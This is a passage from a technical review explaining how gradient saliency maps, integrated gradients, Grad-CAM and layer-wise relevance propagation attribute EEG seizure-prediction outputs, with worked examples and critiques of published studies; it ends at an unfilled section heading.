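# Explaining AI seizure predictions to clinicians: saliency maps, layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP and LIME

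## Seizure prediction and what clinicians ask of an explanation

In epilepsy, abnormal electrical activity in the brain causes recurrent, unprovoked seizures. It affects around 50 million people, and medication fails to control seizures in roughly a third of them. Researchers have tried to predict seizures from recordings of brain activity for about fifty years (Pinto, Coelho and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretable EEG seizure prediction using a multiobjective evolutionary algorithm*), so that a device could warn patients in time to get somewhere safe or take a fast-acting drug. Most current attempts use machine learning models, which usually give an alarm without a reason. Researchers increasingly try to explain the output by scoring the electrodes, moments or signal features behind it. Four scoring methods recur in this work: gradient saliency, layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP and LIME.

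### What an EEG shows

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, usually through electrodes on the scalp. Each channel is the voltage difference between an electrode and a shared reference, or between two active electrodes. Most hospitals place the electrodes by the 10–20 system, which spaces 21 standard sites proportionally over the head. Some patients, typically candidates for surgery, have electrodes inside the skull instead, and these intracranial recordings are cleaner.

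Clinicians describe EEG waves by frequency: delta (0.5–4 Hz), theta (4–8 Hz), alpha (8–12 Hz), beta (12–30 Hz) and gamma (above 30 Hz). A seizure often appears as distinctive rhythmic activity, but so do other things. Kheirollahi and Roshanshah (2026), in *From Handcrafted Features to Functional Edge Learning*, list eye blinks, muscle contractions and heartbeats, all electrically stronger than the brain's signal at the scalp, along with mains interference and slipping electrodes. A useful explanation would therefore show whether an alarm came from the brain or from something else, such as a clenched jaw. This can be hard to determine even with an explanation. Pinto and colleagues used gamma power as an input to their predictor but warned that on the scalp it probably contains muscle activity.

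Researchers divide a patient's recording into four periods. The ictal period is the seizure itself, and the postictal period is the recovery after it. The interictal period is the time between seizures, and the preictal period is the time just before a seizure, when researchers usually assume the brain is already moving towards it.

### From signal to alarm

Pinto and colleagues built a system that follows the usual steps. It cuts the EEG into 5-second windows and computes 24 features for each electrode in each window, including the signal's variance and the share of its power in each frequency band. A search procedure then picks five features per patient, each summarised over several minutes. A classifier, in this case a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability), uses them to label each moment preictal or interictal. Single labels are noisy, so the system smooths them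 with a moving average and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.7.

Deep neural networks often skip the feature step and work on the raw signal or on a spectrogram, an image of power by time and frequency. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 detection algorithms. Seventeen used deep learning, of which 13 took the signal over time and four took spectrograms. *Advanced Multimodal Learning for Seizure Detection and Prediction* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that add body signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and muscle activity.

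The last steps, which turn risk scores into alarms, matter for explanations too. *CG-MambaNet* (2026) counts an alarm only after the risk score has stayed above the threshold for 30 consecutive seconds, and resets it only after 60 seconds below the threshold. An attribution method normally explains the model's score for one window, so it doesn't show how the neighbouring windows, the smoothing and the choice of threshold contributed to the alarm the clinician receives.

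### Detection, prediction and the missing label

Seizure detection means recognising a seizure that is under way or already on the recording. Experts can provide the correct labels, as three board-certified neurophysiologists did for the comparison of 28 algorithms. They marked the seizures independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

Seizure prediction means warning before the seizure starts. According to *Addressing data limitations in seizure prediction through transfer learning*, clinicians identify only the ictal stage, and the preictal stage has no clear clinical definition of when it begins, how long it lasts or whether it is continuous. Researchers therefore assume a length for it, usually by setting two quantities defined in *Automated algorithms for seizure forecast* (Carmo, Abreu and colleagues, 2024). The seizure prediction horizon is the time after an alarm in which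 the seizure should not yet occur, and the seizure occurrence period is the interval after that in which it should. With a horizon of 10 minutes and an occurrence period of 30, an alarm at 14:00 is correct only if a seizure begins between 14:10 and 14:40. Using the same values, researchers label the windows from 40 to 10 minutes before each seizure "preictal" and leave the last 10 minutes out of the training data.

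There is no consensus on how long the preictal period should be, though *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance of neural network-based seizure prediction* gives 30 to 60 minutes as the typical finding. Pinto and colleagues used a search to select a period of 30 to 75 minutes for each patient, most often 50 or 55. In *Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting*, the training label covered 65 to 5 minutes before onset, yet the horizons that worked best ran from about 7 to 20 minutes, depending on the patient. If the shorter figures are more accurate, a good share of the windows labelled preictal in training may contain no preictal activity.

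An expert can check the explanation of a detected seizure by comparing the highlighted part with the seizure on the trace. Clinicians cannot recognise preictal patterns by eye, so they cannot check the explanation of a prediction this way. The highlighted activity might be a real precursor, but it might also reflect the time of day or the withdrawal of medication, both of which alter the EEG of patients in a monitoring unit.

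Carmo and colleagues also distinguish prediction, which raises an alarm, from forecasting, which gives the likelihood of a seizure at regular intervals. A brain may enter a high-risk state and leave it without a seizure, so what happens after a warning does not fully show whether the warning was right.

### Datasets and measures

Five public or semi-public collections supply much of the data in this field.

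- **CHB-MIT** holds recordings of 22 children and young adults with intractable seizures at Children's Hospital Boston. Guttag (2010), in *CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database*, counts 198 annotated seizures, including those of a case added later.
- **TUSZ**, the Temple University Hospital seizure corpus, consists of ordinary hospital EEG, in which trained undergraduates marked the seizures, as Shah, von Weltin and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Temple University Hospital Seizure Detection Corpus*. It has since grown to 675 patients, but its files average about ten minutes, mostly too short to contain a half-hour preictal period.
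- **Bonn** offers 500 single-channel snippets of 23.6 seconds each, in five sets on the university's page *EEG Data Download*: healthy people with eyes open and closed, two kinds of interictal signal, and seizures. It has no preictal class.
- **Siena** covers 14 adults and 47 seizures in about 128 hours of recording, which Detti (2020), in *Siena Scalp EEG Database*, traces to a regional project on seizure prediction.
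- **EPILEPSIAE** provides long-term recordings of 275 patients. Klatt, Ihle and colleagues (2012), in *The EPILEPSIAE database*, presented it as a remedy for the prediction field's lack of good data.

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate describe a seizure alarm best. Sensitivity is the share of seizures that the system catches, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. The false-alarm rate is the number of alarms per hour (for detectors, often per day) that occur without a seizure. Accuracy, the share of all windows classified correctly, is nearly useless here. If a patient has one two-minute seizure in a day, a detector that never fires is still 99.9% accurate. Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024) deliberately leave accuracy out of *SzCORE*, a proposed standard for testing detectors. The standard also separates scoring by sample, which compares labels second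 by second, from scoring by event, which counts whole seizures and false alarms and is mostly what clinicians care about.

The choice of test data matters just as much. *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* (Wang, Yuan and Jing, 2025) cites a model that told seizure from interictal snippets in the Bonn dataset with 99.9% accuracy. On 4,360 hours of continuous EEG from 65 patients whose data no developer had access to, the best of the 28 detectors caught 37% of seizures, with 1.34 false positives a day. Nearly all the developers had reported much better figures for their own algorithms. For 91% of the false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the algorithms agreed. This suggests that false alarms come more from quirks of individual models than from EEG that would fool any detector, which is a decent reason to examine the model as well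 as the trace when an alarm looks wrong.

Prediction is harder still. *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 72.8% on CHB-MIT, a mean warning of 18 minutes and 1.25 false alarms an hour, or 30 a day. The model predicted 97 of 141 seizures, which is 69%, so the 72.8% looks like an average over patients. Alarms this frequent catch some seizures by chance, so although the model beats chance, it does so by much less than 72.8% suggests. A predictor that raises alarms at random at a rate λ catches a given seizure within a period T with probability 1 − exp(−λT), which is 46% when λ is 1.25 per hour and T is half an hour.

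Pinto and colleagues ran a similar check patient by patient on EPILEPSIAE data and found performance above chance in 30 of 93 patients. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested on one intracranial dataset could separate preictal from interictal segments, with scores between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. These results limit what any explanation can do. For the 63 patients in whom Pinto's model did not beat chance, even a perfectly accurate explanation would describe a calculation with no demonstrated link to the next seizure.

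### Kinds of explanation

There are two broad ways to explain such a system's output. The first is to use an interpretable model, whose own calculation serves as the explanation. Pinto and colleagues chose logistic regression because a clinician can read its five features and five weights directly. Other interpretable models compare a new recording with stored examples. The second is to compute a post-hoc explanation for a model that is already trained, without changing it. *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted Models for Zero-False-Alarm Seizure Detection* is a typical example, applying SHAP and LIME to a detector made of many small decision trees. Saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation are also post-hoc methods.

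All four methods produce attribution scores, numbers that measure how much one part of the input (an electrode, a moment or a feature) contributed to one output of the model. Many of these scores are measured against a reference input, called a baseline, and the explanation for a high predicted risk may change with the baseline. A zero signal is a common choice, though a living brain does not normally produce a flat EEG. Another is the patient's average interictal EEG, which is probably closer to the comparison a neurologist has in mind.

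Kheirollahi and Roshanshah want interpretability to earn physicians' trust, help find faults in the model and show whether the model follows known neurophysiology. Pinto and colleagues also want it to help detect bias and avoid needless interventions. These are engineers' arguments about what clinicians need, and they combine several outcomes that a study would have to measure separately.

Trust is a stated willingness to depend on a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often people follow the system's output. Diagnostic confidence is how sure a clinician feels of her own judgement, and diagnostic accuracy is how often that judgement is correct. These four measures can move in different directions. Suppose a neurologist reads 85 of 100 recordings correctly on her own, and a model gets 80 right. If a persuasive heat map led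 her to accept every output, her reliance would rise to 100% and her trust and confidence would very likely rise too, but her accuracy would fall to 80%. To raise her accuracy, the explanation would have to help her tell the model's 20 errors from its 80 correct answers, which is much harder than convincing her to accept them all.

### A two-channel example

A model small enough to work out by hand makes the differences between the four methods easier to follow. It has two inputs. Let *a* be the theta power over the left temporal lobe, measured as the excess above the patient's norm, and let *b* be the same for the right. (The temporal lobe is a natural place to look: 61 of Pinto's 93 patients had temporal lobe epilepsy.) The model's risk score is

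f = max(0, a + b − 1).

As long as the combined excess stays at or below 1, the score is zero. Beyond that point it rises one for one.

The window to explain has *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, so f = 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. When both inputs are at the patient's norm, *a* = *b* = 0 and the score is 0, so the norm is a convenient baseline.

A clinician who believes that this patient's seizures start on the left may want to know how far the score supports her. If she takes each input as that side's contribution, the left contributes 2 and the right contributes 1. These add up to 3, but the score is only 2 because the threshold subtracts 1. The formula doesn't determine how to divide that subtraction between the left and right contributions.

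## Gradient saliency maps

Gradient methods measure how much the model's output would change if one part of the input changed slightly, and they calculate this for every part at once. They require a differentiable model, such as a neural network. Detectors made of decision trees don't meet this requirement because their output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### From one output to a coloured trace

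The calculation starts with a trained model, one window of EEG and a single output to explain. For a seizure detector, this output is usually the logit, the seizure score before the model converts it into a probability. The probabilities of "seizure" and "no seizure" must add up to 1, so the gradient of either one also reflects the other. *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS*, a study of light-based brain recordings, uses the logit for this reason.

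Software then differentiates the logit with respect to every sample in every channel. It uses backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying derivatives. Training uses these derivatives to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the input, as *Classification of Targets and Distractors in an Audiovisual Attention Task* describes for multichannel EEG. A 5-second window from 21 electrodes, sampled 200 times a second, holds 21,000 voltages, and a single backward pass gives the derivative for each one.

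The last step is to colour the EEG by the size of the derivatives. The plainest version takes the absolute value:

S(c, t) = |∂f / ∂x(c, t)|

Here f is the logit and x(c, t) is the voltage in channel c at time t. *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (2026) computes a 3,000-point map this way for each stretch of sleep EEG, without a baseline. Some papers, such as *Convolutional Neural Nets in Chemical Engineering* (2021), differentiate the training loss instead of the logit. The loss measures the distance from the correct label, which is unknown when a seizure predictor raises its alarm.

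On a raw trace, the map marks the moments and channels where a small change in voltage would alter the score most. On a spectrogram, it marks combinations of time and frequency. In both cases it shows how sensitive the score is to each part of the input, not how much that part contributed to the score. The map can highlight a flat stretch because a small spike there would raise the score, and leave a large spike unmarked because making it larger would not raise the score further.

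### From sensitivity to contribution

The simplest correction is to multiply each derivative by the input value, which gives gradient times input:

G(c, t) = x(c, t) · ∂f / ∂x(c, t)

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression, multiplies the gradient by the input to estimate how much each electrode contributed. On a raw trace, these products mark large deflections to which the model is sensitive. A sample at exactly zero volts always scores zero, however sensitive the model is to it. On a spectrogram, the products mark strong power to which the model is sensitive, provided that zero means "no power". Many systems take the logarithm of the power or subtract an average first, which changes what zero means.

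Integrated gradients make the reference point explicit. The user picks a baseline x′, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averaging the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The index i stands for one input value, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual window. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the window and the baseline. This property is called completeness. On a raw trace, the scores show which departures from the baseline raised or lowered the seizure score, and on a spectrogram, they show where power above or below the baseline did so.

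Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on a layer inside the network. A convolutional network slides many small filters along its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a record of how strongly it responded at each position. *Interpretable EEG Emotion Classification via CNN Model and Gradient-Weighted Class Activation Mapping* sets out the calculation for EEG. It averages the gradient of the logit over each feature map Aᵏ to get one weight per filter, then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative totals:

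wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Z is the number of positions in a map. Suppose two filters respond over four consecutive seconds, the first with (0, 2, 4, 0) and a weight of 0.5, the second with (3, 1, 0, 0) and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is (−3, 0, 2, 0). Grad-CAM sets the −3 to zero and highlights only the third second, so the map omits the largest contribution in the window, which counted against a seizure. Software then stretches the map to the size of the input. A raw trace usually gets a broad band of colour over part of the recording, and a spectrogram gets a soft patch.

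### The two-channel example worked through

In the example, f = max(0, a + b − 1), and the window has *a* = 2 on the left and *b* = 1 on the right, which gives a score of 2. Grad-CAM doesn't apply, since the model has no convolutional layer. The other methods give these scores:

| Method | Left | Right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | not meaningful |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
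| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

The plain gradient is the same on both sides because a small increase on either side raises the score by the same amount. It therefore doesn't show that the left was twice as active. Gradient times input does show this, but its scores sum to 3, which is more than the output, because it doesn't account for the threshold.

For integrated gradients, the inputs along the path are 2α and α, which sum to 3α. The output stays at zero until 3α reaches 1, so the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest. Its average is 2/3, and multiplying this by the inputs, 2 and 1, gives scores of 4/3 and 2/3. In effect, the method subtracts two thirds of the threshold from the left input and one third from the right, in proportion to their activity. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. With 32 steps, each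 evaluated at its end, the scores are 1.375 and 0.6875, which total 2.06. Comparing the total with the difference in output is a quick way to check that the steps are fine enough.

The answer still depends on the baseline. A clinician might instead compare the window with the hour before it, when *a* was already 1 and *b* was 0. The score was zero then too, so the difference to explain is again 2, but integrated gradients now assign 1 to each side. A neurologist who suspects a left-sided onset would find two-to-one support in the previous map and none in this one, even though the model and the window are the same.

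In a quiet window with *a* = *b* = 0.4, the total of 0.8 is below the threshold, so the score and its gradient are both zero. All the methods in the table return a blank map, the same as for a patient exactly at the norm, although a further excess of just over 0.2 would raise the score above zero.

A real network's logit is seldom perfectly flat, so even a quiet window produces faint, irregular gradients. If the software rescales the colours for every window, this noise fills the whole colour range and the quiet window's map looks as busy as a seizure's. A clinician can interpret a blank map only if all the windows share one colour scale.

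### Where EEG makes the maps hard to read

Speckle in a saliency map does more damage on EEG than on photographs. A speckled map of a photograph can still show the outline of a dog, but an entire EEG event can consist of only a few samples. A simple detector might score a trace by its total upward voltage movement, f = Σ max(0, xₜ − xₜ₋₁), which is a crude measure of how jagged the trace is. The gradient of this score is +1 at every local peak, −1 at every local trough and 0 on the slopes between them. A noisy trace has a peak or trough every few milliseconds, so its map is a scatter of isolated points. On a clean spike, the map highlights the foot and tip of the steep rise but not the rise itself, which produced the score.

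The same detector shows why the sign of a gradient is easy to misread. Suppose a spike rises from −20 to 80 microvolts. The gradient at the foot is −1, which only means that a higher voltage there would make the rise smaller, though it looks like evidence against a seizure. Gradient times input corrects this by giving the foot +20 and the tip +80, which add up to the rise of 100. But if the electrode's voltage then drifts up by 100 microvolts, the foot's contribution becomes −80 and the tip's becomes +180, even though the detector's score hasn't changed.

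*Efficient and generalizable cross-patient epileptic seizure detection through a spiking neural network* presents a map with this problem for a seizure from CHB-MIT. The map covers 256 time points and 21 channels, with positive gradients in red and negative ones in blue. (The paper calls the technique Grad-CAM but describes the gradient at each input position.) Red means that a more positive voltage would raise the output, which can be true at a harmless moment and false during a discharge, but a clinician would naturally take it to mean "looks like a seizure". Taking absolute values avoids this misreading but removes the distinction between evidence for a seizure and evidence against it.

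Pooling the scores helps with the speckle. Helwan, Henni and Abou-Abbas (2026), in *NOMAD-EEG*, computed integrated gradients for a seizure detector and summed each electrode's positive scores over quarter-second windows (50 samples). That reduces 21,000 scores to 420, few enough for a person to take in. Because the negative scores are dropped, the displayed scores no longer add up to the model's output. Another remedy is to average gradients over several sampled paths, as Gradient-SHAP does; *EEG-Xplain* (2026) credits this with smoother and more stable maps. The study of audiovisual attention averaged its maps over 42 people, which worked because every window began at a known time relative to a stimulus. Such an average describes the model in general but can't explain a particular alarm.

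Gradient maps can understate important features when the model's output or a unit inside the network saturates, meaning that it barely changes as its input changes. The gradient of a probability p equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. For the same logit gradient, a map based on the probability is therefore about 25 times fainter for a confident alarm than for a doubtful one. Using the logit removes this effect, but units inside the network can still saturate. If a unit's output rises with spike height up to 100 microvolts and stays constant above that, a 300-microvolt spike drives the unit to its maximum but gets a gradient of zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline do assign importance to the spike, because they add up gradients along a path that includes the range below 100 microvolts, where the unit still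 responds.

Correlated electrodes are, to my mind, not a flaw that better mathematics can fully remove.

 

Neighbouring scalp electrodes pick up much of the same activity, and the shared reference adds its own signal to all of them. If two neighbours record almost identical signals, models that add the two signals, double the first or double the second will give nearly the same scores on every window, but their gradients will be (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Training can produce any of these models. An electrode that looks dark on the saliency map may therefore record the same seizure activity as the bright one beside it, so a surgeon shouldn't assume the tissue under it is healthy.

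Helwan and colleagues removed 14 of 19 electrodes from recordings used to recognise depression, and the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell only from 0.942 to 0.891. This suggests that the electrodes carry overlapping information. Results for seizures that start in one small area may well depend more on particular electrodes.

Each channel mixes several sources, such as epileptic activity, muscle and electrical noise. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) addresses this by first applying independent component analysis, a statistical technique that separates the channels into signals that vary independently of one another. It then computes integrated gradients for those components instead of for the electrodes. In a recording from the Siena collection, it gave scores for 19 components of a seizure detector's input. These scores are more useful to a clinician, who can act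 on knowing that an alarm came from the muscle component. But someone still has to recognise which component is muscle and which is the seizure, and the separation is itself an estimate.

Grad-CAM works on smoother internal maps, so it avoids most of the speckle but loses detail. A standard ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, shrinks a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid. If the image is a 90-second spectrogram reaching up to 125 Hz, each cell covers about 13 seconds and 18 Hz. The lowest row covers delta, theta, alpha and part of beta. Enlarging the grid makes it look smooth but doesn't restore the detail. The depression study stretched its Grad-CAM maps back to 400 time points, and also used gradient times input because Grad-CAM could not give precise scores for electrodes.

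*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that Grad-CAM maps of BrainOmni, a large pretrained EEG model, had no spatial meaning because the model compresses the channels into a smaller set of internal signals. *Uncovering EEG Patterns Consistently Associated with Cybersickness Discomfort* (2025) notes that Grad-CAM maps also depend heavily on which layer the user picks, whereas integrated gradients pass through the whole model and give finer detail by channel and time.

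### Seizure studies that used gradient maps

The largest of these studies, *A High Accuracy Electrographic Seizure Classifier Trained Using Semi-Supervised Labeling* (2021), used the plain gradient. Barry, Arcot Desai and colleagues had nearly 138,000 recordings from 113 patients with an implanted device that senses brain activity and stimulates in response. They turned each channel into a spectrogram, typically of 90 seconds, and trained a ResNet50 to recognise seizures. It classified 95.7% of channels correctly in patients it had not been trained on. The maps of seizures generally highlighted horizontal and diagonal bands of power within the seizure, while the highlights in the other maps were scattered, often over the spikes that occur between seizures.

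Barry and colleagues concluded that the network relied on seizure activity and had not learned irrelevant features. Their evidence is weak because they inspected the maps by eye and showed only a few, all from correct classifications. The same network reached only 70.1% accuracy on scalp EEG from the Temple University corpus, where chance was 50%. The most common cause of its errors was noise in the recordings, a weakness that the sensible-looking maps from clean data had not revealed.

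The network's input was a colour image of the spectrogram, running from blue for low power to red for high, so the gradient measures how the output responds to changes in a pixel's red, green and blue values. Because green first rises and then falls as power increases, a highlighted pixel shows that its colour mattered, but not whether more power would have raised the predicted chance of a seizure.

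Some of the network's false alarms occurred because the researchers had lengthened short recordings by repeating their opening, which sometimes turned a brief burst into a train of bursts lasting more than ten seconds. A saliency map would probably not have exposed this cause, because it might well have highlighted the repeated bursts and looked reasonable.

Helwan and colleagues selected their examples more carefully. Their detector, a small pretrained model with a linear classifier on top, averaged 79% accuracy across seizure and non-seizure windows in the Temple University data. They computed integrated gradients from a baseline with every channel at its median. To avoid picking flattering examples, they decided in advance to draw one random seizure window that the model had scored above 0.9 and one random normal window scored below 0.1. The seizure map highlighted sharp, high-amplitude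 discharges, while the normal map was almost empty on the same colour scale.

The selection rule prevents cherry-picking, but it also excludes every mistake and doubtful case, which are the windows a clinician most needs explained. The map highlights tall discharges partly because integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the signal's distance from the baseline. Large deflections therefore tend to get large scores even where the model is not especially sensitive to them. A map from the same network with randomised weights would help separate the formula's effect from the model's sensitivity. The authors say that two windows can't show whether the model localises seizures, which would take a comparison with annotated onsets and channels.

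Two studies of CHB-MIT show how easily a map can be judged plausible. *Multimodal Pretraining for Generalizable EEG Representation Learning* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to one correctly detected seizure, which the model had given a probability of 0.717. The highlights were in the middle to high frequencies, and the study interpreted them as a sign that the model had found ictal activity. In *Effiformer*, Aadi, Sukhija and colleagues (2026) made their maps with SHAP rather than gradients. Their highlights were mostly at 3–12 Hz, which they also interpreted as ictal activity. Both readings may be correct, since seizures vary, but a check that either result would pass is a weak test of a map.

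Maps of errors are rarer and more instructive than maps of correct detections. *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025) used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic field, and showed gradient maps of both correct detections and false alarms in one test patient. For real spikes, the gradients were highest around peaks on adjacent sensors, as an expert would expect. For false alarms, they were highest on features that closely resembled spikes. A reader who accepted any detection whose highlighted shape looked like a spike would have accepted these false alarms too.

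The maps should be more useful when an alarm comes from something that doesn't look like brain activity. *Diagnostic and prognostic EEG analysis of critically ill patients* recommends Grad-CAM so that neurologists can verify that the network relies on genuine EEG features rather than artefacts. Zubler and Tzovara (2023), in *Deep learning for EEG-based prognostication after cardiac arrest*, also argue for checking this patient by patient. In the coma studies they review, gradient maps highlighted some of the patterns that experts use, including a suppressed background and spiky transients in patients with a poor outcome. If the map highlights a loose electrode, a clinician has good reason to doubt the alarm, though correlated channels and coarse maps can hide the electrode's role.

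Much less evidence is available for seizure prediction. In a master's thesis, *Machine Learning Based Characterization*, Allard (2022) trained a separate network for each patient to recognise preictal EEG and examined the networks with an augmented form of Grad-CAM. No particular set of features stood out consistently, although some channels strongly influenced whether a window was correctly labelled preictal. The inconsistency may reflect real variation in preictal activity between windows, or the networks may have learned something incidental to the coming seizure.

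## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a neural network's output score among its inputs. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for fully connected and convolutional networks. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains that LRP scores, unlike plain gradients, depend on both whether a feature is present and how strongly the model reacts to it.

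Researchers have used layer-wise relevance propagation to find shortcuts that trained models have learned. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes a copyright tag that happened to correlate with the label "horse" in a well-known set of photographs. The EEG equivalent might be a seizure detector that relies on the mains hum in one hospital's recordings.

### Passing the score backwards

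The network first processes the window while the software stores the activation of every neuron. The output neuron receives a relevance equal to the score. Relevance then moves backward through the network, with each neuron dividing its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its total. If a neuron with a relevance of 3 received 4 from one input and 2 from another, it passes back 2 and 1. A neuron that fed several others adds up the shares it gets from them. The process ends at the input, with an attribution score for every sample in every channel. It takes one forward and one backward pass, as *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) points out, so it needs about as much computation as a gradient map.

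Ideally, no relevance appears or disappears on the way. *Toward the application of XAI methods in EEG-based systems* (2022) writes this conservation principle as a chain of equal sums, one for each layer:

f(x) = … = Σ R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ R⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ Rᵢ

The last sum runs over the inputs. Positive scores mark contributions that raised the output, and negative scores mark those that lowered it. In practice some relevance is lost, mostly to the biases, which are constants that the network adds to its weighted sums. Conservation is also a weak constraint, because giving the whole score to one arbitrary electrode would satisfy it. The quality of the map therefore depends on the rule for dividing relevance.

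### The rules

The basic rule, often written LRP-0, puts the proportional division into a formula:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (xⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ, with zₖ = Σⱼ xⱼwⱼₖ + cₖ

Here xⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k, and cₖ is the bias of k. Relevance passes unchanged through the activation function that follows the sum, such as max(0, z). In a network with no other nonlinearity, the basic rule gives exactly the same input scores as gradient times input, and therefore the same speckle, which is one reason to modify the rule.

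The basic rule can also produce very large scores when zₖ, the neuron's total input, is close to zero. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives 10 from one input and −9.9 from another. Its total is 0.1, so the basic rule passes back scores of 100 and −99, which nearly cancel. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator to prevent this. With ε = 0.1, the scores shrink to 50 and −49.5, and the other half of the relevance is lost. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) uses ε = 0.001 and gives it the same sign as the total. Otherwise, adding an ε of 0.1 to a total of −0.1, for example, would make the denominator zero.

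The gamma rule favours evidence for the output over evidence against it, which tends to give less noisy maps. It replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. *LRP Rule Overview*, part of the documentation for the Julia-XAI software, gives a default γ of 0.25 and applies the same change to the bias. Increasing a positive weight increases a positive contribution only if the activation it multiplies is also positive. Activations are never negative after a max(0, z) step, but the voltage in a raw EEG trace is negative about half the time. A negative voltage multiplied by a positive weight lowers the total, so the gamma rule then magnifies evidence against the output.

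The positive-only rule, written LRP-α₁β₀, ignores negative contributions altogether and divides the relevance among the positive ones:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ((xⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (xᵢwᵢₖ)⁺) Rₖ

The rule also assigns a share of the relevance to a positive bias. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* describes this rule as a common default for images because it has no parameter to set and gives purely positive explanations. However, such explanations don't show a clinician what counted against a seizure.

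The positive-only rule also gives misleading results when the score is negative, as a seizure logit usually is in a quiet window. Suppose one electrode contributes 1 and another −3, for a score of −2. The rule assigns the entire −2 to the first electrode, even though it was the only one that raised the seizure score. Software avoids this by explaining the score of the class that the network chose, which works only if that score is positive.

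### The two channels under each rule

In the two-channel example, with *a* = 2 on the left and *b* = 1 on the right, the score to divide is 2. The threshold acts as a bias of −1.

| Rule | Left | Right | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.91 | −0.73 | 2 |
| Positive-only | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |

The basic rule gives the two inputs the same scores as gradient times input, but also assigns the surplus of 1 to the bias. An electrode map cannot show the bias, so a clinician would see scores that add up to 3. The positive-only rule divides the threshold between the inputs in proportion to their activity, and the result matches integrated gradients from a zero baseline. The gamma rule gives scores between these two and approaches (4/3, 2/3) as γ grows. The ε of 0.5 is far larger than usual, to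 make the loss of relevance visible. With 0.001, the row would barely differ from the one for the basic rule.

All four rules score the left twice as high as the right, so the four maps will look identical if the software rescales the colours for each window. The maps differ when an input counts against the alarm. For example, if the left is 2.5 above the patient's norm and the right is 0.5 below it, the score is 2.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1. The basic rule gives the left 2.5 and the right −0.5, so a red-and-blue map would show evidence for a seizure on the left and against it on the right. The positive-only rule gives the left 1 and the right 0, so a clinician would see a blank right side and could not tell that its low activity had lowered the score.

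Two other choices that affect the result are easy to miss, the treatment of the bias and the baseline. Some published formulas leave the bias out of the denominator, which changes the basic rule's relevances in the original window from (2, 1) to (4/3, 2/3). LRP also has a baseline of zero, which the user doesn't pick, because an input of zero always gets zero relevance. Suppose the same model took total theta power instead of the excess over the patient's norm, which was 3 on each side. The inputs would be 5 and 4 and the bias −7. The score would still be 2, but the basic rule would now give the left 5 and the right 4, which is little support for a left-sided onset.

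### First use on EEG

*Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification* (Sturm, Bach and colleagues, 2016) helped bring layer-wise relevance propagation to EEG, and three of the method's inventors were among its authors. The task was motor imagery, in which people imagine moving a hand or foot and a computer identifies which. The network was small, with 500 hidden units, and took up to 118 channels at 301 time points. The basic rule gave a score for each channel at each time point of a single trial.

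In trials that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, relevance was concentrated in small areas where an expert would expect motor activity. In wrong or doubtful trials, it also appeared at the back and front of the head, which Sturm and colleagues thought might reflect visual activity and eye movements. Such a map would help with a false seizure alarm because it suggests a specific cause for the error.

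The evidence was thin, however. The network averaged 75% accuracy over ten people, against 82% for a standard linear method, and did better in only two of them. The detailed maps came from the person for whom the network was most accurate, at 94%. Sturm and colleagues judged the maps by eye, partly by how closely they resembled patterns from the linear method. The resemblance suggests that the network had detected known motor activity, but it can't establish that the maps show everything the network used.

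### Recurrent networks and the Bonn study

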